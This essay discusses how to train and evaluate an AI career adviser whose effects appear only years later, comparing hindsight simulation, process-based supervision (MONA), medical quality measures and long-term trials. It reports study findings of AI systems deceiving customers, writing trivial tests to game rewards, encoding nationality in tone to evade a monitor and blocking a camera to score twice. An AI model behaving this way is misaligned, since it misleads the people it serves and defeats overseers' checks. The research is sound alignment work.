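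Most of the experiments used *partial hindsight*, which gives the judge limited information about the result, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues show how this can fail. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which option A had for $950 and option B for $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told her that only A had them. She bought A, for a utility of $770/950 \approx 0.81$, and a judge who learned only about her purchase would have seen that it met her requirement. *Oracle hindsight*, which reveals everything, would have shown the judge that B also had adjustable racks and was cheaper. To do the same for a career client, oracle hindsight would have to cover every job the adviser failed to mention.

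### Results in simulation

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the three tasks, they collected 10,000 preference examples for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated another 1,200 examples for testing. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the user, the judge and the world model in the main experiments, so the "human feedback" in the RLHF condition also came from a language model.

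These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, larger model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight, larger model as simulator | 0.35 | 0.18 |

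With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell, until customers would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight feedback raised average utility to 0.18, which is positive but still low for a task in which the assistant can access the product table. The pattern was the same with Llama-3-8B for restaurants and courses, where RLHF raised satisfaction but lowered utility, and RLHS raised utility substantially.

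The third row is the best evidence for the central claim, because the assistant's own model simulated outcomes less accurately but worked nearly as well. However, there is little opportunity for shared blind spots in a shop, because the table shows whether a television has 8K resolution.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, suggests why a model that misleads customers could still simulate outcomes for them. It examined how often the RLHF-trained shopping assistants claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% after it. When the assistant had no information either way, they rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it treated as true. Training seemed to have changed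 this less than what the model told customers. The study did not test RLHS again, but its result fits the idea that a model can predict an outcome it would misdescribe in a sales conversation.

### Results with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States for a shopping task that took about five minutes. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants chose which questions to ask, received answers the model had generated beforehand, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

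| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the first ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the two assistants. The study shows that training on simulated results can help real people make better choices, at least when the simulation concerns a simple fact about a product. It provides much less evidence about regret over time, since the second rating came within minutes and nobody had to keep and use the television.

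In a separate check on the simulated judge, 30 people compared two shops' assistants in each of ten scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in twenty tries.

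The researchers also gave the shopping-trained models standard tests on other subjects. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented information, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering was 57% before this training, 50% after RLHF and 58% after RLHS. Its average score for avoiding invented information on another benchmark, TrustLLM, went from 0.44 to 0.43 with RLHF and to 0.50 with RLHS. The effect on sycophancy was smaller. A measure of how much answers shifted with the user's stated preferences went from 68.5% to 70.0% with RLHF and to 66.7% with RLHS. Honesty about products seems to have carried over to other factual questions, but there is little sign here that it would stop an adviser from flattering its clients.

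### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

The simulated user in the shop only had to choose one of three products or none, but a simulated career client would also have to hesitate, misunderstand the advice and put off the difficult talk with her manager.

Current simulators imitate people poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did. An AI career adviser trained on simulated clients like these might learn to propose plans that work only for people who carry out every step.

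*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks. Some of the simulated behaviour did not appear among real users. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap.

Simulated people can also change too easily. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a single reply. A judge who saw this would think almost any sympathetic remark was a cure. The paper uses reinforcement learning to keep simulated people in character. That should prevent instant recoveries, but consistency alone doesn't make a simulation accurate, since a patient who never recovers is also consistent.

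Real conversations provide a better check. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) has simulators imitate a real user, compares their output with what that user actually wrote, and revises the description of the user accordingly. The simulators use several different models, so the process is less exposed to the quirks of any one of them. Comparing the output with the real conversation can also reveal mistakes that all the models share. But this method works only for behaviour that someone has recorded, so it can't check a simulation of a client's next three years.

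Researchers have also been slow to check whether better simulators produce better assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) claims to be the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects a trained assistant's ability to work with people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also trains assistants against different simulators, but it scores the assistants on checklists of 10 to 12 requirements per task, which a judge can verify immediately.

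### Simulating months and years

Some newer simulators cover longer periods. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 days of people's work and everyday lives, including delayed results of their actions. It produced more storylines that an evaluator judged meaningful, and fewer near-identical actions, than four simpler methods. These tests measure whether the simulated days make a coherent story, but a coherent story may not resemble what would really have happened.

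*MemConflict* (2026) generates four years of a person's history, with changes in job, health and marital status. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), in its longest version, covers a quarter of a year and generates an average of 1,991 conversations per simulated person. Both exist to test AI systems' memory, so their designers didn't need to predict how advice changes a person's life.

A simulator's instructions can also bias a study's findings. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains language models with simulated users whose mental states carry over from one conversation to the next. The instructions for these users specify that beliefs and values change slowly and "only with genuine justification". This is a sensible way to stop them changing their minds at random, but if a developer used them to test whether months of flattery would erode a client's ambition, the instructions would make the test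 less likely to show that it does.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) applies a similar idea to recommender systems. Simulated users react to ten rounds of recommendations. The researchers attribute 48% of the simulator's errors to chance or to circumstances it could not observe. The simulator predicts only engagement, and predicting how someone's life goes would be much harder.

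### Could a simulator stand in for three years?

Unlike a real study, a simulator could run the same client's life with and without the advice, to approximate a comparison that nobody can observe in reality. It could also run each life a thousand times, so that reckless advice would not look wise just because one client's start-up happened to succeed. Telling good advice from slightly worse advice takes thousands of real cases, and simulated ones are far cheaper. But extra runs would not correct a simulator that uses the wrong probabilities.

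In the job adviser example, a simulator that overrated the lives of people who used the adviser by just 0.1 points would show a gain of 0.05 points instead of the true loss of 0.05. To detect an error that small, the team would have to follow thousands of real clients for three years, in the kind of trial that the simulation was meant to replace.

A cheaper first test is to check whether a simulator can reproduce the results of completed trials. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a month-long trial in which talking about emotional topics was linked to worse emotional health only after repeated conversations. A simulator that missed this would be a poor guide to the effects of three years of advice. The year-long survey by Zhang and colleagues offers a longer but weaker comparison. The team should test the simulator on unpublished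 results, because published ones may be in the language model's training data.

A team might at least be able to use one trial for several versions of the adviser. People reply differently to each new chatbot model, but what happens to nurses after they resign depends mostly on hospitals and employers. The team could estimate those later results from long-term records of nurses and simulate only how clients respond to the new model's advice. It would need to account for differences between nurses who resign and those who stay.

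Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a world model may not capture complex chains of cause and effect over long periods. They suggest simulations that adapt to the situation, and user models that reflect individual preferences and attitudes to risk. Their definitions also keep the user's preferences $\theta$ fixed, leaving open which values should count when the adviser changes what the user wants.

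*Position* (2026) urges developers to offer an optional mode that serves users' long-term wellbeing, with rewards for results such as less regret and steady progress towards their goals. Simulated outcomes could help train such a mode where known rules determine the later result. A judge may not realise that resigning in March forfeits a bonus due in April, or that cashing in a pension at 40 will leave a client short of money at 70. A simulator with the right contract and pension rules could show the judge both consequences before the judge rates the advice. It would have much less information for predicting whether a client will like her new colleagues.

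## Supervising how decisions are made instead of their results

Process-based supervision checks how a decision was made instead of judging its results. For example, a reviewer of career advice can check right away whether the adviser asked the client what she wants from a job, even though nobody can know yet whether she will like her new colleagues.

### Breaking a long task into short ones

In 2022 Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, argued that developers should, wherever they can, supervise how AI systems make decisions instead of the results. People often trust a piece of work before seeing any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

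Ought gives the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. An AI could clarify her question, search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on people like her, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A person can judge how well the AI does each task without waiting to see whether the iron helps. Developers can then train the AI on human demonstrations and ratings of each task.

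Supervising how decisions are made suits tasks with no usable results. Ought lists personal planning, public policy and forecasts covering decades as examples, and describes gathering outcome data for such tasks as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". AI improves more easily at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. Supervising the process also gives an AI no reason to fake results, because it isn't rewarded for them. For example, an AI adviser rewarded for clients' satisfaction in three years could gain by changing what they approve of, which wouldn't help it if it were rewarded for asking good questions today.

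Most systems will fall somewhere between the two approaches, and Ought illustrates the range with an AI that advises a business. At one extreme, developers train it on profits or other long-term results, so it learns to choose whatever looks good in hindsight. At the other, it learns to imitate actions that a supervisor has examined with other AI tools and endorsed beforehand. In the middle, the supervisor narrows the choice to several actions that look about equally good in advance, and a predictor of long-term results picks one.

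For the job adviser, counsellors might approve four possible replies and use a surrogate index to choose among them. This limits the damage a flawed index can do. Suppose the four replies are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve. On average, the winning score will be too high by about 1.03 standard deviations of those errors. With 10,000 such replies, it would be too high by about 3.85 standard deviations. Without a counsellor to screen them, some of the 10,000 might also score well because they flatter the client.

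A company that supervises partly by process and partly by results might not do so for long. Ought concedes that training a whole system on one metric can almost always improve that metric, and that computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and then abandoned them. A reader of Ought's post asked why a company would keep the separate steps under strong pressure to optimise for results. The job adviser's developer would face that pressure before it had any three-year results, so it would probably optimise for something it could measure by the end of the quarter, such as how many clients renewed their subscriptions.

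### Approval without credit for what follows

Even if people reward each step, ordinary reinforcement learning also credits early steps for later rewards. An AI can therefore learn to take a step now because it makes a high reward easier to get next month. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, proposes a way to remove that incentive. The method trains the AI to maximise only the immediate reward for each step, and that reward includes approval from a person who considers the step's likely later effects.

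Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$ and $a_i$ the action the AI takes. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with an overseer's opinion, so training favours the action that maximises

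$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose that in a first conversation the adviser can either ask a client what she wants from work or tell her that her friends don't understand her career. Counsellors score the question 0.6 and the remark 0.4, because they find the remark slightly odd. The remark would lead her to rely on the adviser, so she would rate next month's conversation 0.9 instead of 0.5. If later rewards count in full, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the remark, which earns $0.4+0.9=1.3$ in total, over the question, which earns $0.6+0.5=1.1$. MONA favours the question because it compares only the counsellors' scores. The counsellors don't need to work out how the remark would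 affect her, as long as they score it lower than the question.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. MONA is meant to prevent the kind that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later gain. The adviser can still earn a higher reward by making a single reply look better than it is, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot cure sycophancy. A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings of separate replies already ignores later rewards, and such chatbots still flatter people. MONA would matter more for an adviser trained over months of conversations with the same client. Even then, its success would depend largely on whether the approval came from the client or from someone with less reason to enjoy the flattery.

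Liang and colleagues showed judges simulated results to try to reduce this kind of flattery. Farquhar and colleagues respond that feedback given in hindsight can bring back multi-step reward hacking. For very capable future systems, they consider it safer to judge decisions before their results are known and to reduce flattery in other ways.

### What happened in the tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, with the same rewards for both. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were correct, but its instructions did not mention whether the tests covered the whole problem.

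With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Asked for code to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, explains this result in an interview with Filan (2025). If the rating had depended only on correctness, ten trivial tests would have scored as well as ten thorough ones. Lindner thinks the rating model also scored thorough tests somewhat higher, and that this is probably the main reason MONA's model did not write trivial ones. He regards that as realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd. But it means MONA needs an overseer with at least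 a vague sense of what good work looks like.

The loan test is closer to the problem of supervising advice. The model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only its summary. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

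Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that scored higher than was possible without using nationality, although a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but warned of an extremely low margin for an English teacher with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

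A reviewer who read the hacking model's summaries would have seen five sensible points about income and employment. An AI adviser could similarly write a balanced list of reasons in a tone that pushes the client towards a decision the adviser reached on other grounds.

The researchers then changed the source of approval. They gave each summary to a copy of the model that was no longer learning, let it decide on the loan, and rewarded the summary with the score for that decision. Nationality began to influence decisions again, even though the training was still short-sighted. When approval depends on later outcomes, the AI has a reason to influence them. For the same reason, MONA would lose much of its protection if a developer based approval on simulated years of a client's life. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer should often predict how useful a step is without watching what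 the AI does next.

The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the original team's released data for the neural-network version. The agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and never after training with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

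The researchers got that near-perfect figure with a perfect overseer, whose approval they calculated from an agent that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced this with approval from small models trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the best of these runs, the agent didn't hack, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most versions ran only once. An agent this poor at pushing boxes has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

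### What MONA gives up

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training because it isn't designed to maximise total reward. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating, as in the loan test, but some may have come from real skill. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced that move, since no human overseer would have approved of it. They did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems because they thought developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking in them.

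MONA can provably do at least as well as an expert, measured by the original reward, if its approval equals the expected reward from having the expert take over after each step. For career advice, the approval would have to reflect each step's value over the following years, which nobody knows.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related problem in 2020, which Filan puts to Lindner. An overseer who looks ahead may imagine the wrong future. She might approve of a book's first paragraph because she expects a bestseller, without realising that the finished book will be propaganda. Career counsellors make such errors even when nobody deceives them. If they overestimate how happy a promotion will make people, they will approve of the steps towards it, and the AI adviser will learn their mistake.

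### A process standard for the job adviser

A counsellor who scores each reply by instinct may be inconsistent, so the developer could give reviewers a written standard. This invented example has five rules. *Base rates* measure how often something happens to people in a similar position.

| Rule | What the reviewer checks | How the adviser could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the client wants | She stated her aims before the adviser recommended anything, and the recommendation depends on them | It asks, then gives everyone the same advice with their own words inserted |
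| State uncertainty | It says what it doesn't know and what would change its advice | It ends every reply with "nobody can be certain" |
| Give base rates | The figure has a source and describes people like her | It chooses the one true figure that favours its recommendation |
| Prefer reversible steps | It looked for ways to try the new work before she resigns | It suggests unpaid leave without asking whether her employer allows it |
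| Suggest other sources of advice | It names a person who would know and a question to ask them | It adds a line about consulting a professional, which she skips |

Suppose a nurse asks whether to leave her hospital for a health-technology start-up. An adviser that follows the rules in earnest would learn that she mainly wants to stop working nights. It would tell her how many firms of that size and age survive for three years, and admit that it knows nothing about this one's finances. It might suggest asking the hospital for a day post first, and talking to a nurse who left the start-up last year.

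Reviewers could check whether conversations follow a rule far sooner than they could check a person's life satisfaction. If 5% of conversations break the rule, a random sample of 2,000 would estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 330 hours, which a team of ten could finish in a couple of weeks.

Reading transcripts would not catch most of the hollow compliance in the table. The loan researchers found the hidden use of nationality by changing one fact and checking whether the decision changed. A team could similarly give the adviser pairs of invented clients who are identical except that one wants security and the other wants adventure. If both get the same recommendation, the adviser asked about their aims but did not use the answers. To test how the adviser uses base rates, the team could make the start-up unattractive enough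 to reverse the adviser's apparent preference and see whether it quotes a different figure for the same risk.

The team could also check the adviser's stated probabilities against events that happen soon. For example, about 70% of the clients it gave a 70% chance of an interview within a month should get one. To check the last rule, the team could ask a random sample of clients a week later whether they had spoken to anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues found that an agreeable AI can leave people feeling they have discussed a problem enough, so a line at the end of the chat may not get many of them to talk to a friend.

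An adviser rewarded in training for passing all these checks will learn whatever behavior passes them most easily, so Goodhart's law applies to checklists too. The team should therefore keep some checks, such as the paired clients, out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a new version.

### Who says these are good rules?

Wilson and Gilbert found that people are often happier with choices they cannot undo, which is evidence against the rule about reversible steps. Levitt's coin-toss study is also evidence against it, because it suggests that delaying resignations could keep some clients in jobs they would be glad to leave.

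The main objection to process-based supervision is that a rule meant to improve people's lives is justified only if following it tends to do so, and somebody has to have measured that. Otherwise, a team could approve many well-reasoned conversations that leave people worse off. Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a reviewer checking whether doctors suppressed extra heartbeats after a heart attack would have approved treatment that was killing patients.

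Medicine has faced this problem for decades. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), the physician Avedis Donabedian distinguished three things to assess. *Structure* is the setting, such as a hospital's equipment and its staff's qualifications. *Process* is what the staff do for patients, and *outcome* is what happens to the patients' health. For the job adviser, structure would include the model and its access to employment data, process would be the conversation, and outcome would be the client's later life.

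Donabedian knew that outcomes could take decades to appear and depended on much besides medical care. He thought assessors could judge care by its process, but wrote in a 1988 article that they must already know that the process makes good outcomes more likely. He added that routine assessment is not designed to establish this, so the knowledge has to come from separate research.

Hospitals can supervise heart attack treatment by checking whether patients got aspirin, because a large trial has already measured its effect on deaths. The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, included 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Over five weeks, 9.4% of those given aspirin died of heart attacks, strokes or similar causes, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting that difference takes about 2,600 people per group, so a hospital that treats 200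 heart attacks a year would need about 25 years to see it in its own patients.

Even good process measures are a poor guide to which hospitals have the best results. Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues reported in 2006 that the standard measures of heart-attack care in American hospitals explained only 6% of the variation in hospitals' 30-day death rates. The treatments may still work, because hospitals differ in many other ways, and a treatment that nearly all of them provide can't explain much of the difference between them.

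A sound rule can also do harm once hospitals have to meet it. American hospitals used to report how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. Doctors under time pressure began giving antibiotics to people who turned out not to have pneumonia. The authorities extended the limit to six hours and later dropped the measure.

No trial like ISIS-2 has tested whether the job adviser's five rules help clients. The closest evidence is discouraging, because the British advice trial screened out harmful replies and still found no lasting benefit over chatting about hobbies. A developer could test the rules by giving a random half of clients an adviser that follows them. This trial would have to be as large and as long as any other trial of the adviser but, as with relationship-seeking, developers could also use the result to make decisions about later models with the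 same habits.

AI researchers have met Donabedian's condition in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to score each step of a solution and another to judge solutions by their final answers. Each model then picked the best of many attempted solutions to each problem. The model that scored steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the other. The researchers could show this because they had an answer key, which doesn't exist for decisions such as whether to become a nurse.

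The objection is weaker against some rules than others. An adviser should not claim to know things it doesn't, even if false confidence would make clients slightly happier. It should ask what a client wants because the decision is hers. People can defend these rules without evidence about satisfaction scores, but they would need evidence to claim that the rules improve clients' lives.

### What happens when people expect an evaluation of their process

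Psychologists have studied a similar choice in how people are held accountable. Under *process accountability*, people expect to justify how they reached a decision, while under *outcome accountability* they expect to be judged by the result. Early experiments favoured process accountability. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing course of action if they expected to be evaluated on their decision process rather than its outcome.

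In later work, Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) asked people to make predictions from several clues. Process accountability improved their judgements when each clue added a separate amount to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. The facts in career decisions often depend on each other in this way. A long commute may be a minor nuisance for one client and impossible for another whose father is ill. Reviewers who check five rules separately could miss how the facts fit together.

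In the most relevant study, which lasted ten months, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, for how they reasoned, or for both. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning was better at getting people to share useful knowledge with others. People accountable for both forecast more accurately than the reasoning group and shared more than the accuracy group.

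This counts against relying on process alone, but it also suggests that outcomes help more when they arrive soon enough to learn from. The forecasters could learn from results while the tournament was still running, whereas counsellors who waited three years for each result would learn much less. The experiments also studied people, who may reason differently when they expect to explain themselves, so the findings apply more to organising the human reviewers than to training the adviser. It would be sensible for reviewers to judge individual conversations by the rules, and for researchers to use average outcomes to revise the rules.

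### Would such an adviser be any good?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that supervision of this kind can remove the incentive it targets. But he doubts that a powerful AI trained this way would get much done, because it would aim only to make its next step look good to an auditor, whether or not the project succeeded. It would write every email as if nothing would happen after the auditor approved it, whereas even a lazy employee knows that she will have to deal with the reply.

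The auditor would then have to supply all the judgement about what helps the project, and Byrnes thinks she would usually know too little to do so. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. The question might be crucial or pointless. To pick it out from a million similar proposals, the auditor would need to understand the whole design, and her audit would begin to resemble redoing the project. Byrnes expects particular trouble with steps meant to gather information, because their value is hard to explain beforehand. He also expects the AI to give increasingly elaborate explanations and eventually to manipulate the auditors with them.

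Some of these problems affect career advice less than aircraft design, because career advice involves fewer steps and the client needs to understand the reasons anyway to make up her own mind. If an AI adviser found an option as surprising as AlphaGo's move, it couldn't just ask her to trust it and quit her job. It would have to explain why the option was good.

But reviewers also need context to judge a reply. A client may once have mentioned that she would never move far from her father, so in the twentieth conversation the adviser asks how often she visits him. A reviewer who sees only that reply may think the question intrusive. If reviewers have to read all twenty conversations, the 330 hours become 6,600. If they read only the reply, training may favour replies that look sensible to a stranger over replies that suit this client.

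Supporters of process-based supervision can answer that Byrnes is comparing it with an adviser nobody can build, one trained on how clients' lives turn out over thirty years. Ought's case is based on tasks for which developers have no results to train on, and giving such long-term advice is one of those tasks. The realistic alternative is an adviser trained on results that arrive quickly, such as ratings and renewals. An adviser that is only as good as its reviewers may be better than one that has become very skilled at pleasing clients.

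Whether anyone can check the results depends on the decision. A developer with a million clients a year can measure average effects after three years, so it has no excuse for never checking its rules. A family deciding whether to emigrate with a disabled child may have no comparison group, because too few families have faced the same choice. Even after the move, the quality of the reasoning behind the advice may be all that anyone can check.

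## Acting on findings that arrive late

If the job adviser's developer recruits people for a trial during 2027 and follows each for three years, it will have a result at the end of 2030. By then it will probably have replaced the model, and the people who planned the trial may have left. Whether the result changes anything depends largely on what the developer set up in 2027.

### What the developer has to set up first

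The developer needs to keep records of which version of the adviser each client used, what it told them, and which group they were randomly assigned to. If clients from 2027 turn out to be doing badly, a team without those records can't tell whether those clients used the March version or the more flattering one that replaced it in June, so it doesn't know what to fix.

The company also needs **consent to follow-up**, permission obtained at the start to contact people in three years and link their answers to the records. If it first asks in 2030, clients who blame the adviser for a bad move may refuse to speak to it. People in the holdout, who have never heard of the study, have little reason to reply either. The comparison could then be biased, because the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

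The **holdout** has to last for the full three years. Companies find this hard because, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, it means maintaining extra software and possibly denying people a better product. They count at least seven platforms that run some tests of single features for three months or more, but three months is only a twelfth of the time this trial needs. If a manager gives the holdout the adviser after eight months, the trial can no longer compare three years with the adviser to three years without it.

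Agreeing on a threshold in advance prevents an argument that nobody can settle afterwards. Suppose 25,100 people per group answer the final survey, and the adviser's clients are 0.03 points less satisfied than the holdout, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.005. The product manager and a researcher could then both be right when he says the trial found no significant harm and she says it failed to rule out a loss bigger than 0.05.

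A rule written in 2027 could require the developer to withdraw the adviser unless the trial rules out a loss of 0.05. On this result, the developer would have to withdraw it. But with a trial this size, the developer would also have to withdraw a completely harmless adviser about 20% of the time. It has to decide whether that is acceptable before it knows the result.

Finally, **someone needs the power to change or withdraw the system**. A research team that can only send a memo to the department selling subscriptions doesn't have that power. If the tested model is no longer in use by 2030, the person with that power can still order checks on whether its successors show the same harmful behavior.

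### How many people use the adviser before the result

The developer could run the comparison in two ways. It could release the adviser to everyone except the holdout, in which case about four million people would use it over the four years. Or it could give the adviser only to the 67,600 people in the trial's treatment group and make everyone else wait. That is the number of recruits it needs if 37.1% of them answer the last survey. The two designs give about equally precise answers, but expose very different numbers of people:

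| | People who use the adviser before the result | Total effect if it lowers satisfaction by 0.05 | Total effect if it raises satisfaction by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release first, with a holdout | 3.93 million | −197,000 points | +197,000 points |
| Trial first | 67,600 | −3,400 points | +3,400 points |

Releasing the adviser before testing it would leave clients' total satisfaction about 193,000 points lower than testing it first if the adviser is harmful, and higher by the same amount if it is helpful. Each person's satisfaction is counted three years after she used the adviser, so withdrawing it at the end of 2030 would not prevent all of the loss. Roughly three million clients would not yet have reached their third year, but they would already have had the advice and many would have acted on it.

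Let $p$ be the chance that the adviser is harmful, $L$ the average loss if it is, and $G$ the average gain if it isn't. On these numbers alone, releasing first is better when

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the possible loss and gain are equal, the developer should release the adviser unless the chance of harm is above 50%. If the loss would be three times the gain, that limit falls to 25%. But if people could recover two thirds of that loss once they learned of it, the remaining loss would equal the gain, and the limit would return to 50%.

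The severity and reversibility of harm vary within one product. A client can easily undo a poor change to her CV, but she may never rebuild a pension she has cashed in. The developer could therefore release CV help immediately and keep pension advice inside the trial. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for instance when someone's redundancy offer expires on Friday.

The formula treats 25,000 people losing two points each as equal to a million people losing 0.05 points each. Many people would consider the first outcome worse, and a developer who agrees should give large losses extra weight. Large losses are also easier to detect early. A trial needs only 680 recruits per group to detect an average loss of half a point, so the developer could start with a few thousand clients and expand if they are well. This staged release protects people from severe average harm, but its early stages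 would miss an average loss of 0.05 points.

### Learning before the final result

As results come in, the developer could also gradually send more clients to whichever version of the adviser looks best. Computer scientists call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. An algorithm repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and gets feedback only on the option it chose.

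Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, tackled a bandit problem with slow payoffs at Spotify, the audio streaming service. Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that listeners would keep returning to over the next 60 days. If it waited 60 days to judge a new podcast, the podcast would no longer be new. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It learns from older podcasts, whose 60-day records are complete, how much people usually listen on each day and how well early days predict later ones.
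2. It uses those patterns as its starting belief about each new podcast, including how uncertain that belief is.
3. For each listener, it randomly draws one plausible 60-day pattern for every podcast from its current beliefs, and recommends the podcast with the highest total. An uncertain podcast sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm keeps trying it.
4. As each day's listening data arrive, it revises its beliefs about all 60 days, including those still to come. Then it returns to step 3.

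Step 4 resembles a surrogate index, but the algorithm also tracks how unsure it should be. For the job adviser, let $\bar{y}_1$ be the average mood after two months among $n$ clients of a new version. Past versions had an average mood of $\mu_1$ and an average three-year satisfaction of $\mu_2$. The new estimate of later satisfaction is

$$\mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\Sigma_{11}+V_{11}/n}\,(\bar{y}_1-\mu_1),$$

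where $\Sigma_{11}$ is how much average mood varies between versions, $\Sigma_{12}$ is how closely it moves with later satisfaction, and $V_{11}$ is how much mood varies between clients.

Suppose $\Sigma_{11}=0.01$, $\Sigma_{12}=0.005$ and $V_{11}=4$, and the first 400 clients' mood averages 0.2 points below usual. The algorithm lowers its estimate of later satisfaction by 0.05 points. With 40,000 clients it would lower it by 0.10, because chance could explain less of the drop. But if later satisfaction normally varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation remaining after the update is still 0.094 with 400 clients and 0.087 with 40,000. The algorithm would send fewer people to the new version without ruling it out, and surveys at six months and a year would reduce the uncertainty further.

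Spotify researchers compared this approach with a system that learned only from complete 60-day records, in a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. For recently released podcasts, each recommendation shown under the new approach led to over 50% more days of listening in the following 60 days. Across all podcasts the gain was 7%, although people started slightly fewer new ones. The live version ranked podcasts by its best estimates, without the random draws in step 3.

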